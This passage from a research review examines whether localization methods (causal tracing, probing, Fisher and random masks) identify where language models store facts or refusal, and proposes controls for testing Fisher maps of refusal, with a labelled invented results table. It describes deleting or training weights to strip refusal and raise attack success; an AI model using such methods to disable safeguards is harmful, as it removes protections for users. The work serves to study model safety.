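Even so, training can make a location control a behavior that it didn't control before. Deleting weights can't add new information in this way, so Wei and colleagues' experiments, which zeroed weights, are less vulnerable to this objection. They still need controls, because deleting many weights can break a behavior by damaging something more general.

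### Causal tracing and factual edits

Wang and Veitch's result fits earlier findings about factual knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. Causal tracing adds noise to the words that name a fact's subject, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. It then copies in activations from a clean run, a few layers at a time. If this restores the answer, the copied activations carry information about the fact.

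The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They used ROME, an editing method, to replace each fact with a false one, repeating the edit at different layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of -0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

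Those percentages are partly due to a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing facts and strengthening them. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

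They suggest this happens because an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others. They don't conclude that the tracing results are wrong, because tracing measures where activations carry a fact, which may differ from the best place to change it. They also point out that a successful edit alone doesn't show whether the location was necessary or the best one available, or whether edits work better where the localization signal is stronger.

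### A reply based on mechanisms

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that some localization methods are more useful than others. They distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. Some feed-forward layers look up information about the subject, and other components then extract the relevant part and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it may favor components in the extraction stage. Editing those components could leave the fact accessible by another route.

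They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations and selected the feed-forward layers where accuracy rose quickly (layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B). They fine-tuned only those layers to make the model give new answers, then compared the result with that of training an equal number of parameters chosen by causal tracing or at random.

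All the methods did well on the original prompt when used to change the sports that the model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to a multiple-choice format. In a relearning test that retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the athletes, models edited at locations found by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers for the other half, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

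In a related experiment, the researchers made a model forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives the model's accuracy on those players afterward, where lower is better, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Original prompt (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
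| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

The lookup layers were a far better choice than the components found by causal tracing. Their advantage over training all the weights was much smaller, at 8.6 points on multiple choice and 1.8 on MMLU. Guessing among four sports would give 25%, so a score of 11% suggests that the model still knew the right answer but was avoiding it. The random components are a weak control because training them caused little forgetting even on the original prompt.

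A better control is a random set of feed-forward layers. Guo, Syed and colleagues describe this control, random components and unrestricted training as competitive with the lookup layers in the relearning test, although the lookup layers still did best. Their results are therefore good evidence that understanding the mechanism can help edits carry over to new question formats, but weaker evidence that it helps prevent relearning.

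### Experiments with known storage locations

Later studies removed one source of uncertainty by planting information in chosen weights, as Chang and colleagues had done to test localization methods. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned two models on 90% of the questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. They then taught the models the remaining 10% by training only the outgoing weights of a random 10% of feed-forward neurons. They tried to remove the new information by training either those weights or an equal number from other neurons.

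Knowing the true location gave no detectable advantage. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, every p-value was above 0.3, and sometimes the wrong location did better. But each comparison used only five seeds and could easily have missed a moderate difference, so these results don't prove that the locations are equally good. With NPO on Llama, for example, forget quality was -8.6 in the true location and -9.5 elsewhere, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.9.

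In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) present evidence that location does matter. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters to memorize private details about invented people. They divided the people into six groups and allowed each group's data to change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. After unlearning, they measured how well the weight changes distinguished the weights that stored the forgotten data from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

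For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, suppressed the answers nearly as well as a method that was given the true locations. But SimNPO scored only 0.515 for location, while the informed method scored 0.915. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and checked whether the suppressed addresses returned. The informed method leaked the fewest addresses. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, however, SimNPO was generally just as resistant to this fine-tuning.

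The two studies may be compatible. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention right after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the information came back. Training the wrong weights could hide information as effectively as training the right ones but leave more of it recoverable. LACUNA doesn't establish this because the informed method also used a different loss function from SimNPO. Applying the informed method's loss to a random mask of the same size would isolate the effect of location.

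*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) separates where a model stores a fact from where to edit it. For planted facts, a localization score identified the storage location almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same kind of scale. But the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Always using a LoRA addition, wherever the fact was stored, would have been the better choice for 35 of them. The best weights to train also depended on the loss. Equal-sized selections made for NPO and SimNPO had an IoU of about 0.14, so they shared only about a quarter of their weights.

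### A Fisher mask against random masks

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Fisher scores, but in image classifiers. They made a ResNet-18 forget one class of images by training it on random wrong labels for that class. In one version, they trained only the half of the weights with the highest empirical Fisher scores. In others, they trained the half with the largest gradients, a random half, or all the weights.

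To check what remained inside the network, they averaged its internal features for five images of the forgotten class and tried to recognize other images by their similarity to that average. On CIFAR-10, this recovered 93.4% of the forgotten images with the Fisher mask, 93.2% with the gradient mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% for a network retrained without the class. The Fisher mask therefore removed no more internal information than a random one.

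The masks also depended little on the particular class. Gradient masks for different classes had an average IoU of 0.397, almost the same as the IoU between a class's mask and one computed from the retained images (0.395). Two random masks of this size would have an IoU of about 0.333. The Fisher and gradient masks selected nearly the same weights, with an IoU of 0.83 to 0.94, so Fisher masks probably depend little on the class too.

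Habbati and colleagues attribute the similar outcomes to the gradients. Before any masking, about 92% of the gradients' squared magnitude was in the later layers, so any mask that left enough of those layers trainable would lead to much the same update. A mask that covers 1% of a language model might behave differently, but a similar experiment would be a good way to test it.

### A procedure for checking a Fisher map

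The recommended procedure below combines the controls from these studies. None of the studies carried out all of it, and none applied it to Fisher scores for refusal.

| Step | What to do | What would count against the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | Before computing scores, choose sensitivity, necessity or specificity, and the smallest effect that would matter | The results support only a weaker claim |
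| 2. Recompute the scores | Use labels sampled from the model as well as dataset labels, prompts from another source, and new random seeds | The masks overlap little more than chance, or only some of them affect refusal |
| 3. Build control masks | Select equal numbers of weights from each matrix at random, by SNIP score and by size | The Fisher mask has no more effect than the random masks in step 4 |
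| 4. Ablate | Delete each mask, then measure attack success and general ability on held-out prompts | Refusal survives, or general ability falls along with it |
| 5. Try an optimized edit elsewhere | Train only the Fisher mask to stop refusals, then do the same with each control mask | The control masks work equally well |
| 6. Repeat after fine-tuning | Fine-tune the model on ordinary data, delete the old mask again and compute a new one | The old mask no longer has more effect than random masks |

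Testing a claim about sensitivity requires adding small, equal amounts of noise to weights instead of deleting them, much as Qi and colleagues perturbed their top-ranked weights. Testing a claim about specificity requires both parts of step 4, and the held-out prompts should include harmless requests that look dangerous.

Changing the labels in step 2 may make little difference on ordinary tasks. Sung and colleagues got an average GLUE score of 82.5 whether they chose weights by true or empirical Fisher scores. But they trained the chosen weights afterward, and they did not test firm refusals, where the two scores should differ most. The new seeds should apply to the sampling of prompts and labels and, where possible, to the model's training.

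The random masks in step 3 should select as many weights from each matrix as the Fisher mask does. Otherwise the Fisher mask could outperform them just by choosing the right layers, which would be useful to know but wouldn't justify scoring every weight. With 19 random masks, a Fisher mask that was no better than random would have a 5% chance of outperforming them all. Deletion changes large weights more than small ones, so at least some of the random masks should also match the Fisher mask in total squared weight.

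If a SNIP mask works equally well, the Fisher score adds nothing for this purpose, although the Fisher map isn't necessarily wrong. The same is true if a magnitude mask works equally well, and in that case prompts and gradients may also be unnecessary.

In step 5, each mask needs its own learning-rate search, because a rate tuned for the Fisher mask could make the others look worse. Success at a random location counts against the claim that only the mapped weights can control refusal, but it doesn't refute the claim that those weights are necessary, which step 4 tests. For a map of knowledge instead of refusal, the comparison should include new question formats and a relearning test, where differences between locations may be easier to see.

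The result can also depend on mask size. Chen and colleagues found that their original circuit had no substantial advantage over random components, but a larger version did better than random. Researchers should therefore test several sizes and report the results for all of them.

Finally, a non-significant difference is not evidence that two masks are equivalent, because a small experiment could make any mask look no better than random. Habbati and colleagues chose a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and used two one-sided tests to check whether the data ruled out a larger difference in either direction.

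### An invented set of results

Suppose a team claims that 1% of a chat model's weights are necessary for refusal and specific to it. The numbers in this example are invented. Before any change, the model's attack success rate is 2% and its general accuracy is 70%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate is 10%.

| Test | Fisher mask (%) | SNIP mask (%) | Largest weights (%) | 19 random masks, range (%) |
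|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success after deletion | 62 | 66 | 30 | 3–11 |
| General accuracy after deletion | 61 | 64 | 48 | 68–70 |
| Attack success after optimized training | 93 | 94 | 92 | 88–95 |
| Attack success after fine-tuning, then deleting the old mask | 24 | 27 | 22 | 10–19 |

Fisher masks computed from two different sources of harmful prompts have an IoU of 0.30, far above the 0.005 expected by chance, and using either mask raises attack success to about 60%. The estimate is therefore not just an artifact of one dataset, although the exact set of weights it selects varies with the prompt source.

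The deletion test supports a limited claim that the masked weights are necessary for refusal. Deleting them stops the model from refusing most harmful requests, and no random mask has nearly as large an effect. The model still refuses 38% of the requests, so some refusals don't depend on these weights. The evidence that the weights are specific to refusal is weaker, because deleting them also lowers general accuracy by 9 points, compared with at most 2 for the random masks. SNIP does slightly better on both measures, so the team has no reason to prefer Fisher scores for choosing which weights to delete.

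Optimized training removes refusal almost equally well whichever weights are trained, so freezing the mapped weights would not stop someone from removing it by training others. The map also becomes much less useful after fine-tuning. Deleting the weights it originally identified then raises attack success by 14 points, compared with 60 before fine-tuning. The team could report that deleting these weights disrupts most refusals in the original model, at some cost to general ability, but not that refusal is located in them.
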